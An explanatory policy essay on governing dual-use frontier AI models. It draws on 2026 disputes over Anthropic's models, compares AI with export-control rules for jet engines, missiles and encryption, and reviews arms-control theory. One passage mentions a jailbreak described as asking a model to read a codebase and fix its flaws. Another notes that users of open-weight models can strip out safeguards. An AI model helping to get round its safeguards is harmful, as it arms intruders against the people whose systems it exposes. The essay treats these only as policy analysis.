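# Governing dual-use AI models that combine national security capabilities with economic value

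## National security and economic value in one AI model

Dual-use AI models are general-purpose systems with both civilian and military or other security uses. The strongest models of 2026 write software and assist research for ordinary paying customers. They can also find flaws that let intruders into computer networks, and unreleased models have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Governments have usually treated military and civilian technologies as separate objects under different rules, which is hard to do when one model has both sets of abilities.

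Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of public benefit, said Anthropic had expected for years that AI systems would come to have national security properties, and that these are "intertwined with their economically valuable properties". He was speaking on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, in the episode *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, recorded on 17 June 2026. He said these properties usually belong to separate products. Somebody builds a jet engine that can go into civilian aircraft, somebody else builds a missile, and the government treats them differently. He called managing the combination "novel territory". In both The Transcript Desk's edited transcript and a rougher one from CEOInterviews.AI (2026), Clark compares a civil engine with a whole missile rather than with another engine, which makes the distinction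 look clearer than it may be under export law.

Clark had a stake in this issue. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, and the company was in daily talks about the order. But OpenAI, a competitor under no such order, had described much the same difficulty in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

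In March Clark had used a different comparison, telling the journalist Derek Thompson in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026) that AI is "like a factory that produces cars, micro scooters, animals, and nuclear weapons". Before AI, he said, people had dealt with "specific technologies built by specific industries for specific purposes", which was in many ways simpler. On this comparison, the task is to decide which of the factory's products to release. Clark treated nuclear weapons as the easy case. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, to test what AI understood about nuclear technology, so that the company could avoid releasing models with knowledge of weapons. Biology was harder, because something too risky to offer to everybody may still be very valuable to science.

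The June wording goes further. If a model's national security capabilities and economic value really are intertwined, an inspector is examining a single product that is both a commercial product and a weapon.

### The basic terms

MIT's *Defining "Dual-Use"* traces the term to nuclear materials that could be used for weapons or energy after the Second World War. American export law now defines it more broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* describes a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. An "item" here is something that one party can transfer to another. It need not be dual-use to fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover purely civilian items and some exclusively military ones that do not warrant control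 under the stricter arms regulations. Investors use the term even more loosely, for start-ups that sell to both government and commercial customers. None of these definitions addresses how hard it is to separate the two uses, which is most of the difficulty in governing AI models.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available at the time, so the set of frontier models keeps changing. Each model has an architecture, which is the design of its network, and weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with both and enough computing power can run the model.

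Most customers use a model through hosted access, sending requests over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners this way, through its own interface and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). A provider that hosts a model can read or filter requests, close an account, or switch the model off entirely.

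Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. In Clark's factory analogy, the developer has given away both the factory and its gate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters, and can tamper with the model as they like. It also says that open-weight models have real benefits, including decentralising power and making safety research possible, and that the advanced ones are only several months behind the leading closed models.

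### Object, capability and use

A rule about technology can apply to an object, a capability or a use, and people arguing about AI often switch between these without saying so.

Government controls have traditionally targeted objects. Missiles, chips and files of model weights are all objects that officials can put on a control list, though a file is much easier to copy than a missile.

A capability is what an AI system can do, regardless of who holds it. The US executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" by capability, as one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that officials set through classified tests. But some capability lies outside the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a language model, which generates outputs, from an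 agent, which also selects and carries out actions, and from a deployed service, which has its own infrastructure and permissions. Autonomy, memory and access to resources depend on the system built around the model. Two companies could build quite different products on the same weights, and a test of the weights alone would miss the difference.

Computer-crime law applies to use, meaning what a person does with a model. Breaking into a bank's network is an offence whether or not the intruder had a model's help.

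A missile's design shows what it can do, and what it can do shows how it will be used. A frontier model's capabilities do not reveal its use in this way. Suppose a programmer who maintains a hospital's booking software gives a model the source code and asks for a list of security flaws. An intruder who wants the patient records has obtained a copy of the same code and sends the same request to the same model. Both receive the same list. The programmer then repairs the flaws, while the intruder writes a program to exploit one of them. The two cases differ only in what happens after the model answers, on a computer the provider cannot see.

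OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be part of responsible patching or could help someone exploit a system. The word "my" is little help in telling which, because a provider can't easily check who owns a file, and anyone can read open-source code. Some requests are clearly malicious, such as stealing credentials, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse them. But reviewing code for flaws is routine, and much of security professionals' daily work looks to a provider like the early stages of an attack.

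The example became a real dispute in June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. This is only Anthropic's account. The company had received only verbal evidence, and the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

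Banning the model or limiting its ability to find flaws stops both the intruder and the programmer. A law against break-ins does not affect the programmer, but the police can usually enforce it only after a break-in, and only against people they can reach. Most of the alternatives to such a law are attempts to act earlier without restricting too many legitimate users.

### How this differs from ordinary military use

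Armies use trucks, electricity and spreadsheets, but few people would argue that spreadsheets need special rules because of their military use. A sceptic can fairly ask why AI should be different.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that AI is an enabling technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, so nobody should try to regulate "AI" as such. Regulators should instead ask whether a particular system is acceptable in a particular role. That seems right for many systems. A program that recognises targets for a drone and a program that schedules hospital beds are separate products, and a government can write separate rules for them. The argument helps less with a frontier model, because a single system has both the national security capabilities and the economic value.

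Entanglement is a narrower claim than "AI has military uses". Capabilities are entangled when the same skills in one model give it both security-relevant and commercially valuable abilities, so that limiting one ability limits the other. Electricity is not entangled in this sense, because an army's need for it does not make a household's supply dangerous. The skill that lets a model repair a customer's software, however, is much the same skill that lets it find vulnerabilities to exploit. Anthropic describes the cybersecurity strength of Mythos Preview as "a direct result" of its broader coding ability. In April, Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reported Clark's remark that Anthropic had come to expect such capabilities to be "sort of inherent" in its next really big model, rather than something its staff would have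 to draw out.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes much further, calling civilian and military AI development "completely inseparable" and restricting one while permitting the other "structurally impossible". It contrasts AI with nuclear power, where reactors run on low-enriched uranium, weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and monitoring enrichment levels gives some means of verification. The contrast is useful because no comparable measurement of a model's weights would show an inspector which customers mean harm. But the conclusion is too strong. The paper itself describes the two as identical technologies in different deployment contexts, and a hosted provider can control deployment, at least in part, by deciding who gets an account, which requests to block and what to log.

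How widely a model is used also matters. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) compares AI with two older dual-use technologies. In its account, railways spread everywhere but had no destructive potential, while nuclear technology was highly destructive but stayed relatively secure under government control. AI can both spread widely and cause substantial destruction. The comparison is rough, since railways did carry armies to war. Still, it explains why a government might tolerate the entanglement of security capabilities and economic value in a tool that a few laboratories hold, but worry about it in one that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

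### Why the question became practical in 2026

In the United States the work falls largely to three bodies:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the export rules for commercial and dual-use items, as RPI's *Identifying Items Controlled by EAR* explains.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and evaluates frontier models for capabilities relevant to national security; Clark, in written answers to the U.S. Congress (2025), asked lawmakers to put it on a permanent footing.
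- The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, has a director who decides under the June order which models count as covered.

In April 2026 Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that treats AI as both a strategic asset and an attack vector, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A national security order against Anthropic followed on 12 June, three days after the public launch of its Fable 5 model, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos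 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter conveying the order. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every customer. It had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 December the National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that both had restricted access to the findings.

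### Where policy can intervene

A developer or a government can intervene at five points between the chips that train a model and the person who uses it.

- At the model, the developer can try to remove a dangerous ability, train the model to refuse, or add a classifier safeguard, a separate filter that blocks or redirects requests and answers it judges dangerous. The risk is over-blocking, as when the hospital's programmer gets the refusal meant for the intruder.
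- At the user, the provider leaves the ability in place and gives it only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Clark floated this on the podcast, with drug developers as his example.
- At release, a government or an outside tester examines the model before the public gets it, which works only if the tests find what matters and somebody has the authority to act on the result.
- At the border, export controls determine which countries and which nationals may have the technology. American law can treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export too, which it calls a deemed export.
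- At the inputs, a government can restrict the advanced chips that developers need to train and run large models. Chips are physical goods, so this is the point most like traditional arms control, and also the furthest from any particular misuse.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer vet users, enforce a filter or respond to an order by switching the model off. Open-weight models follow closely behind the leading closed ones, so restricting a hosted model may provide only months to repair software and replace weak cryptography, unless something also slows the spread of comparable weights.

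## How export law keeps a civil jet engine apart from a missile

Clark's two examples, the jet engine and the missile, come from an industry where American officials have spent decades writing rules to separate civil goods from military ones. A company that wants to sell an engine abroad must classify it to find out whether it needs a licence. The company checks the arms list, then the commercial list. If the engine is on the commercial list, the company also checks the country, the buyer and the use.

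### The two lists

The State Department administers the United States Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. As of 9 July 2026, Category IV of the list covers missiles, rockets and bombs, and Category XIX covers gas turbine engines, a type that includes jet engines (eCFR, *The United States Munitions List*). Some entries name a product, such as the T700 helicopter engine. Others set a physical threshold, and many depend on whether the product was "specially designed" for a military purpose.

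If nothing on the arms list describes the product, the company checks the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security maintains. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. In 9A001, the 9 stands for aerospace and propulsion and the A for equipment. In 9E003, the E stands for technology, which in export law means the know-how for developing, producing or using something. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. Items that fall under the regulations but have no entry are labelled EAR99, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, and most can be exported without a licence.

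Whether a product falls on either list often depends on whether it is "specially designed," a term whose legal definition has two steps. A product provisionally meets the definition if its development gave it the properties responsible for a controlled level of performance, or if it is a part for use in a controlled product. It no longer meets the definition if one of several exclusions applies. The exclusions include screws and washers, and any part that matches, in function, performance, form and fit, a part used in an uncontrolled product already in production.

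A paragraph in the arms list's engine category names certain military engines whose specially designed parts stay on the list, including the F119 and F135, which power the F-22 and F-35 fighters. A part used only in those two engines is a candidate for control. A part that the F136, another named engine, shares with the F110 falls outside the paragraph because the F110 is not named, even though it also powers fighters. Two parts that look alike could therefore differ in legal status because of the other engines that use them.

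### Country, buyer and use

A product on the arms list generally needs State Department approval wherever it is going. For a product on the commercial list, the exporter looks up the destination country and the reasons for control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Country Chart*, which has countries down the side and reasons across the top. A cross where the two meet means the exporter needs a licence or a valid exception.

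The exporter must also consider who will ultimately use the product (the end user) and how they will use it (the end use). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) widened the restrictions on sales to military users or for military uses in China, Russia and Venezuela. The Bureau's *EAR Table of Contents* also includes an Entity List, an Unverified List and a Military End-User List, which name particular parties. An ordinary product can therefore need a licence because of the customer alone.

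### Three engines

The outcomes below are for an airliner's turbofan, a fighter engine, a cruise missile engine, and a fourth case close to the missile engine.

| Engine | Where it falls | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter turbofan | Munitions List, Category XIX(a) | At least 15,000 pounds of thrust, plus an afterburner or another listed feature |
| Cruise missile engine | Munitions List, Category XIX(c) | Special design for a cruise missile, at any thrust |
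| Small engine not designed for a missile | Commerce Control List, 9A101 | Thrust, fuel use, weight and rotor diameter |
| Certified airliner turbofan | Commerce Control List, 9A991 | Civil certificates for the engine and the aircraft |

Thrust alone can't separate the fighter's engine from the airliner's. CFM International, a joint company of General Electric (GE) and the French manufacturer Snecma, began with a plan for a single-aisle airliner engine with 20,000 pounds of thrust, well over the 15,000-pound line. The fighter engine is on the arms list because it also has an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust. A steerable nozzle or a special design for 30 seconds of sustained inverted flight would also put an engine this powerful on the list. Airlines have no use for most of these features, and an inspector can see some of them.

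An engine specially designed for a cruise missile is controlled whatever its performance. But a company might develop a small engine for another purpose that would also fit in a missile, so entry 9A101 sets limits based on size and performance. It covers engines that produce more than 400 newtons of thrust (about 90 pounds), burn no more than 0.15 kilograms of fuel per newton per hour, weigh less than 750 kilograms dry and have a first-stage rotor less than a metre across. An engine must meet all four conditions. Civil-certified engines above 8,890 newtons are exempt, and a 20,000-pound airliner engine produces about ten times that thrust.

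Entry 9A001 covers aircraft gas turbines that incorporate certain controlled technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion regarding Application of ECCNs 9A001.a and 9A003.a* (2013) explains that an engine "incorporates" these technologies if its maker used them to develop or produce it. An advanced airliner engine can easily meet that description, but a note exempts it based on two certifications rather than any measurement of the engine. A civil aviation authority in a listed country must have certified the engine, and a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on arms and dual-use exports, must have issued a civil type certificate for a non-military aircraft with that engine type. The engine then falls under 9A991, alongside standard civil aircraft components.

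The Bureau of Industry and Security at first read the note to ECCN 9A001.a so narrowly that engines of the same model and configuration could fall under two different numbers. After a company objected that this was illogical, the Bureau consulted the Defense Department and agreed in its *Request for Advisory Opinion Regarding the note to ECCN 9A001.a* (2013). Once an engine has qualified, others of the same model and configuration stay in 9A991 even in a different kind of aircraft, unless a modification would require a new certification. The Bureau reasoned that the list does not classify identical items differently just because their end uses differ, and that any such control belongs in the separate rules on end use. It added that selling these engines for military use in China still required a licence.

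So the law gives two identical engines the same classification and requires a check on the buyer.

Exporting a civil engine may require a licence even when the engine is for a civil airliner. In April 2020 Forecast International, citing Reuters, reported that the US government had licensed GE to export LEAP-1C engines for China's C919. The C919 had no type certificate at the time, which may be why the exemption did not apply.

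### The 300-kilometre line

Export law's clearest numerical thresholds are for missiles. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement among supplier governments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2018) aligned the American commercial list with its technical annex. The regime's best-known threshold is the ability to carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The Munitions List has one entry for rockets and missiles that meet both figures and another for those that reach 300 kilometres with a smaller payload, and it marks both for missile technology control.

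The definitions of range and payload leave little room for evasion. Range is the greatest distance the system can travel in stable flight, with full tanks, no wind and the best trajectory, regardless of operational restrictions or limits on its data links. Payload is all the mass it can carry that is not needed to keep it flying. A manufacturer couldn't get a rocket under the range limit by adding software that ended every flight at 290 kilometres. Applying the same logic to an AI model would mean judging it with its safeguards off.

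The threshold applies to civil rockets as well as military ones. Space launch vehicles are in the same two entries as missiles, so a launcher for weather satellites gets the same treatment as a ballistic missile of similar reach. The test is what a rocket could deliver, which is easier to establish than what its owner intends, but it puts much peaceful space business under arms rules.

Export controls can also loosen as an item becomes more widely available, even if its capabilities stay the same. Civil drones able to fly 300 kilometres have faced missile technology controls regardless of payload. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) eased the rules on some civil drones. According to Barker's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports*, these included 300-kilometre drones with lighter payloads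 bound for allies and partners. A final rule followed on 13 August. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, it was meant to reflect that buyers could now get formerly sensitive items around the world.

### Why officials can enforce these rules

An inspector can weigh an engine, measure its rotor and look for an afterburner. Engines are also few enough to count, and sellers know who buys them. CFM International reports more than 42,000 engines delivered and over 600 operators. When the US Air Force ordered 28 CFM56 engines in 1997, they cost about $3.3 million each, based on the figures in CFM International's *USAF Orders CFM56 Engines Valued at $93 Million* (1997), and the company knew which types of aircraft they were for.

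Copying an engine is also slow. GE and Snecma started from the core of an existing military engine and still expected to spend about $350 million on development. The heads of Snecma and GE's aircraft engine business agreed to work together in 1971, and the first airlines signed up in 1979. A rival with only a finished engine to take apart would find it harder, because it could not learn everything about how to cast a turbine blade from the blade's shape.

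Separate production lines also help, because a company can put guards and background checks around its military work without slowing its civil work. They are probably the weakest of these supports, since civil and military engines may share parts, research and engineers well before they reach separate lines.

A file of model weights has no equivalent of an afterburner, and copying it takes no factory.

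### The know-how inside both engines

The comparison between engine and missile is weakest in the hot section, the combustor and high-pressure turbine, where the metal has to survive extreme heat. Better materials and cooling there let an engine run hotter, which is valuable to both airlines and air forces.

Export law controls this knowledge directly. Part of entry 9E003 covers the technology required to develop or produce blades from single-crystal or similar alloys that last more than 400 hours at 1,000°C under a stress of 200 megapascals. Blades that good are useful in both military and commercial engines, so under a note to the entry, the same knowledge can fall under different rules depending on its history. Hot-section technology falls under the arms regulations if it was designed specifically for military purposes or developed mainly with Defense Department money, and under the commercial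 regulations when a company actually applies it to a commercial engine programme.

The technology used to make a product can face tighter control than the product itself. A certified airliner engine moves to the relatively lenient classification 9A991, but the technology used to make it does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) noted that exporters may not use a licence exception meant for low-risk destinations to send certain engine software and technology, including some under 9E003, to any destination. The commercial list also controls software specially designed to lay out the cooling passages inside turbine blades.

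Airlines have to maintain their engines, so the controls on engine technology exclude documents about calibrating, removing or replacing damaged units, even when the unit is a whole engine. Development and production know-how, such as how to make the engine's blades, remains controlled even when a mechanic uses it for repair or overhaul.

### The bomber engine in the airliner

The CFM56, which GE and Snecma agreed in November 1971 to develop, is the best test of the comparison. Its core (the compressor, combustor and turbine at the centre of the engine) came from the F101, which GE was developing for the B-1 bomber. In 1973 GE planned to export the core to France, where Snecma's components would complete the engine.

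In 1972 the US government refused the licence on national security grounds. According to GE Aerospace's *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, Treasury Secretary George Shultz objected that the deal would give a foreign government critical technology that the United States had paid for, years before the F101 could enter service on the bomber. A sponsored article in FlightGlobal adds that the Defense Department feared the core technology would reach the Russians.

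GE came back with a compromise in early 1973. Peter Flanigan set out the terms for President Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs*. GE would delay exporting the core until late 1974, take charge of integrating the engine and keep the most sensitive testing in the United States. It would also pay the government $20,000 for each engine. Based on GE's sales estimates, these payments would return about $80 million of the roughly $100 million the government had spent on the relevant part of the core.

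Nixon's advisers disagreed about whether this was enough. The State Department wanted to grant the licence as GE had requested. The Defense Department thought the physical safeguards inadequate, wanted about $100 million in repayment, and would have preferred to refuse the licence and press for an all-American engine. Flanigan thought such an engine unlikely because neither GE nor its main domestic rival, Pratt & Whitney, seemed willing to pay for a new engine alone. He also expected American participation to prevent an all-European consortium, though he conceded that the deal would strengthen foreign competitors in the longer term. He recommended approval with a security agreement, and Shultz, who by GE's account had objected earlier, now agreed.

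Nixon and the French president, Georges Pompidou, cleared the political obstacles at a summit in Reykjavik in May 1973, according to CFM International. The formal decision followed on 4 June. It required an agreement with France on physical security and protection of the technology. It also required an understanding, unrelated to military security, that France would not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft.

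The precautions also covered assembly. According to a Wikipedia article on the engine, GE built the core in the United States and shipped it to a locked room at Snecma's plant. Even Snecma's president could not enter the room, where GE employees mounted the French sections onto the core. The assembled engine then left the room for finishing.

At $20,000 an engine, GE's estimate of $80 million works out to about 4,000 sales. CFM International has since delivered more than ten times as many engines, counting the later LEAP. A permanent refusal would have put much more business at risk than anyone was arguing about in 1973, though an all-American engine might have won some of it. The civil engine also returned to military use, and the Air Force's 1997 order was for tankers and reconnaissance aircraft.

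The Munitions List still includes the F101, a bomber engine, among its named military engines. The relevant paragraph excludes parts that a named engine shares with an unnamed one that has been in production. The CFM56, an airliner engine, is unnamed, so under that wording a part used in both engines can fall outside the paragraph, although hot-section parts have a separate entry.

### How much of the separation is physical

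The term "separable" describes some finished products well. An afterburner is a physical component that airlines have little reason to buy, and most civil aircraft have no use for an engine built to fit in a cruise missile. The two products Clark named, an airliner's engine and a complete missile, are plainly different objects.

The airliner's engine and the bomber's had much the same core, and the separation between them was mostly a matter of rules. Officials relied on a delay, a locked room, a treaty partner's promises and, later, a certificate that changed the engine's classification without changing the engine. This worked fairly well because the sensitive part was the method of making the core, which GE could keep to itself while selling engines to airlines. Hosted access similarly lets a developer keep an AI model's weights while customers use the model. But when a model finds software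 flaws, the sensitive part is often the answer itself, which the customer receives in full.

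## Earlier technologies that resisted separation

Officials could sort most jet engines by an afterburner, a rotor diameter or a civil certificate, but many technologies have had fewer such markers. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe examine why governments have managed to limit some dual-use weapons by agreement but not others. They point out that almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains very little. They explain the difference by two narrower properties, distinguishability and integration.

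### Telling uses apart, and the price of looking

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes: what the technology looks like, how far military and civilian development diverge, how differently military and civilian users deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. A battleship scores high because its guns and armour are conspicuous, and disguising it as a merchant ship would make it a worse warship. Biotechnology scores low, partly because some of the relevant agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses.

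Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Nuclear technology has a few important and expensive uses, mostly at isolated sites. Ships and drones have many uses in many places, and drones spread further as they became cheaper.

Low distinguishability lets a country disguise cheating as civilian activity, so its rivals need better intelligence or inspectors to detect it. High integration makes that scrutiny more dangerous to the country under inspection. Suppose two countries agree to limit armed drones. Inspectors checking that a civilian factory isn't secretly making them would also learn how the country could expand drone production in a war, and perhaps how its best commercial power systems work.

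The two properties combine in four ways:

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range rockets after 1970) | Inspections are risky, but intelligence from outside is often enough (warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | Inspections are necessary and states can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | Inspections are necessary and states refuse them (cyber weapons) |

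Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Satellites and spies can't establish whether a rival is complying, so any agreement needs inspectors inside the rival's facilities. But the technology is in so many of those facilities that inspectors would see far more than the agreement covers, so a state that wants the limit may still reject every way of checking it.

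### The record of arms control

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24, from torpedoes to hypersonic vehicles. Five changed category over time, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they used case histories to grade both properties as high or low, then looked at whether governments reached an agreement and what monitoring they accepted.

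They judged that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral. The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known surface pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed limits on missiles.

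Space weapons and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart as spacecraft grew more capable. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit had no inspection provisions, because American officials were confident they could recognise such a weapon from the ground. Later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans, who regarded it as a civilian vehicle, struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose enough about American space systems to create an unacceptable risk.

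Biological weapons are the main exception in the dead zone. Governments agreed to ban them, but Vaynman and Volpe count the case as moderate support for their theory because the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol. A sceptic could fairly count it as a miss, since the theory predicted no agreement. Two neutral cases, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, produced no agreements, for reasons that may have little to do with the technology. In the other three neutral cases, victors imposed limits on defeated countries.

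Vaynman and Volpe devised the theory and also graded the cases themselves, and the dead zone contains only five episodes. One is motor vehicles, which few governments can have wanted to limit. In the others, which cover cyber weapons, drones and space systems, governments considered limits but didn't agree on any. The study also leaves out technologies that only support or enhance weapons, such as electricity and cryptography. Vaynman and Volpe say that including these would have made the theory look stronger, because states had little to gain from limiting them. The exclusion still matters for AI, which is the same kind of enabling technology.

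### What the theory predicts for AI

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe expected international control of military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Anything that revealed a system's purpose would probably be in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States would refuse that access because it would expose methods also used in many other weapons and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe suggested limiting behaviour instead of capability, and accepted that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

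They returned to the problem in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), where they reject the popular idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A nuclear inspector who visits a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector with access to a leading AI model's algorithms and training data might learn a great deal about the country's army and industry.

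The chapter makes a more hopeful case for making AI-enabled weapons recognisable on purpose. Its precedent is the missile silos, which the two superpowers built to survive an attack and which incidentally made arms control easier. Leading states and companies could form an "AI cartel" and require military AI to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on distinct hardware or stay on isolated networks. Companies might join because governments are large customers or because they fear exclusion from a market. American chemical firms had a similar motive to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, since they faced possible losses of $600 million a year outside it. By the chapter's own account, the scheme depends on no country gaining a long or decisive lead, because a large enough prize would make cheating irresistible.

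Watermarks might help an inspector recognise an AI-guided missile. They would not help distinguish a programmer from an intruder who sends the same code to the same commercial model, because neither is using a military system. The cartel separates armies from civilians, but much of the concern about frontier models is that some civilians will misuse them.

The computers that train a model are easier to see than the model, because a large training cluster is a physical installation with thousands of chips, a power supply and cooling. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computation. But the records that would verify a declaration could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of espionage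 restricts the data, thinner data leaves doubts about compliance, and opponents use the doubts to demand more intrusive checks.

His historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. A compute threshold for AI training would also become outdated, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.

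### From treaties to a government's own rules

All of this concerns agreements between rivals. A government regulating companies on its own territory can order them to hand over records and can punish an official who leaks them. It has much less reason to fear inspection than a state inspected by a foreign rival, so the half of the dead zone problem that comes from exposing secrets shrinks. Detection is still a problem, because an official reading the logs sees the same ambiguous request the provider saw. When a technology is widely used, a domestic rule aimed at a few dangerous users also burdens everyone else, through lost business and slower work rather than exposed secrets.

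Export controls fall between treaties and domestic rules, since one government writes them but the users are abroad. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that how easily civilian and military uses can be told apart therefore depends on the buyer's country as well as the technology. From the 1990s, American policy was to approve dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen its armed forces. This policy required some confidence about which Chinese companies were civilian. Kot argues that this confidence declined as the Chinese state, private firms and military industry became more closely connected, and that Washington moved towards restrictions on the whole country.

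Kot's thesis rests on a single case, and other motives surely played a part. Still, it identifies a weakness in how export law handles engines. Identical products get the same classification and officials check the buyer, but that check depends on how well they know who the buyer is and whom the buyer answers to.

The United States has tried several other ways to separate the uses of a single technology. It weakened encryption for foreign customers, made the GPS signal less accurate for civilians, and placed an entire class of satellites under arms export rules.

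### Encryption and the weaker export version

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and shops need it as much as armies do, but until 1996 the United States controlled many commercial encryption products as munitions. American companies that wanted to sell abroad commonly offered a version with weaker encryption.

Key length gave officials a convenient number to regulate. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

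In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, but left products designed or adapted for military use on the Munitions List. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) cited growing legitimate private use and the value of the market as reasons. It also treated source code as a product rather than information, because anyone could easily turn it into a working program. Posting source code on an internet site that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions.

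The Bureau of Export Administration's detailed rules, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), kept the limits on encryption strength. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. A company could export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to work on "key recovery", a design that would let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's knowledge. The company had to show progress every six months to renew its permission. The controls applied even where foreign firms sold comparable products. They covered source code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book.

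Within a little over three years, the government had given up most of this. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Sales to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained banned. Companies could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments, but they needed a licence for other sales to governments. A later rule with the same title dropped the distinction between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries. Officials were now largely regulating who bought encryption rather than how strong it was.

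The weak versions of encryption remained in use after the export rules that produced them ended. Web servers kept supporting them so that old software could still connect, and in 2015 researchers found two attacks that exploited this support, FREAK and Logjam. FREAK used old 512-bit RSA keys, according to Threatpost (2016). Logjam targeted another method of agreeing on a key, which the export rules had also limited to 512 bits.

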